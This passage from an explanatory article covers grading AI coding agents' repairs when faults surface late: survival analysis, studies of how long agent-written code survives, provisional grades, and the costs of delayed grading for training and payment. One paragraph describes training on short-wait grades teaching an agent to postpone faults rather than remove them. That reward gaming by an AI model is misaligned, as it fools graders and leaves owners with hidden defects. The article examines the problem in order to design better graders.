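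The Kaplan-Meier estimate assumes that the unfinished patches are as likely to fail later as the others. This assumption is reasonable if observation stopped on day 10 only because the data ended then, but doubtful if the owner stopped watching those patches because they looked safe or replaced them because they looked risky.

Replacement also changes the question, because a patch that is no longer in use can't fail. If the owner replaced the three patches on day 10, 80% is the correct share that did not fail while in use, and 75% estimates the share that would not have failed without replacements. Gurov once confused two such questions. The program that loaded the data treated rewritten lines as if somebody could still delete them, for an average of 1,081 days, so some features of the code appeared to protect lines increasingly as they aged.

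Unequal observation times can also distort comparisons between agents. A new model's patches have had less time to fail than an old model's, so a plain count of faults favours the new model. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) included agent-written lines that were younger than its human-written ones, so as a check it compared survival at 90, 180 and 270 days, using only a period with plenty of both kinds.

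Faults in the same project often have a common cause, so treating patches as independent exaggerates the evidence. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) compared code by the agent Devin with human code in 22 analyses. When they treated lines as independent, 15 of the analyses showed Devin's code being modified sooner than human code, but only 3 did when they allowed for lines in the same project changing together.

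It also matters which later events a grader counts as faults. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) found in *Will It Survive?* that only 35.6% of the changes to agents' code were bug fixes. A grader who treated every later change as a fault would penalise agents whose code other people extend.

### Provisional grades

Until the waiting period ends, the grader can give a provisional grade, such as "no known fault after 10 days". Unlike a plain "pass", this grade shows how long the repair has been observed. If the requirement is "no fault within 30 days", the grade becomes final on day 30. If the requirement is that the repair never cause a fault, every positive grade remains provisional.

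Even a 30-day pass may need correcting if a fault was present but hidden. For example, the owner of a backup job might discover on day 200 that it was already writing empty files on day 1. A grading scheme therefore needs a rule for late discoveries. It can define the requirement as "no fault discovered within 30 days", which makes the grade final but lets hidden faults through, or it can allow corrections at any time.

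Provisional grades also weaken the evidence from a clean record. If an agent has completed 100 daily episodes without a known fault and the waiting period is 30 days, only about 70 episodes have complete follow-up. The 3/N bound on the chance of a fault appearing within 30 days of an episode is therefore about 4.3% rather than 3%.

Defect prediction already uses grades that can change. As *IRJIT* (2022) describes, researchers label a code change defective as soon as somebody finds a defect in it, and clean if nobody has found one by the end of a waiting period. If a defect turns up later, they change the label. A prediction program trained on these labels has to use old examples or labels that may be wrong.

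Developers who train agents on delayed grades face the same choice. At the rates Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, about 45 of every 1,000 pull requests need a fix within 30 days, and half of those need it in the first week. A developer who grades after a week would reward about 22 of the faulty pull requests as successes. Waiting the full 30 days would avoid those errors, but the model would learn from each episode more than three weeks later than with a one-week wait.

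These errors are worse than random mistakes because they all favour slow faults. With a seven-day wait, a repair that delays a crash by three days fails, while one that delays it by three weeks passes. Training on such grades can teach an agent to postpone faults instead of removing them. Varying the waiting period unpredictably would make postponement less reliable, but the grader would still miss faults that appear after the longest wait.

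Revoking a grade doesn't undo the training that used it. The developer can penalise similar behaviour in later training, but the model keeps the bad habit in the meantime. Or the developer can return to a version from before the mistaken grade and repeat the training without that grade. The later the fault appears, the more training the developer has to repeat.

When a grade determines payment, the owner can hold back the fee until the grade is final or pay at once and reclaim the money after a fault. At $100 per daily episode, the owner holds about $3,000 of the agent provider's money at any time with a 30-day wait, and about $9,000 with a 90-day wait. An owner who pays at once bears the risk that the provider can't or won't repay.

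Both arrangements also give the provider a reason to blame a fault on another change and the owner a reason to blame it on the agent. Saved copies of the system and an agreed tracing method can limit these disputes, but somebody has to pay for storing the copies and investigating the faults. Owners may reasonably choose a shorter wait for cheap, reversible changes and a longer one for changes that could cause serious damage.
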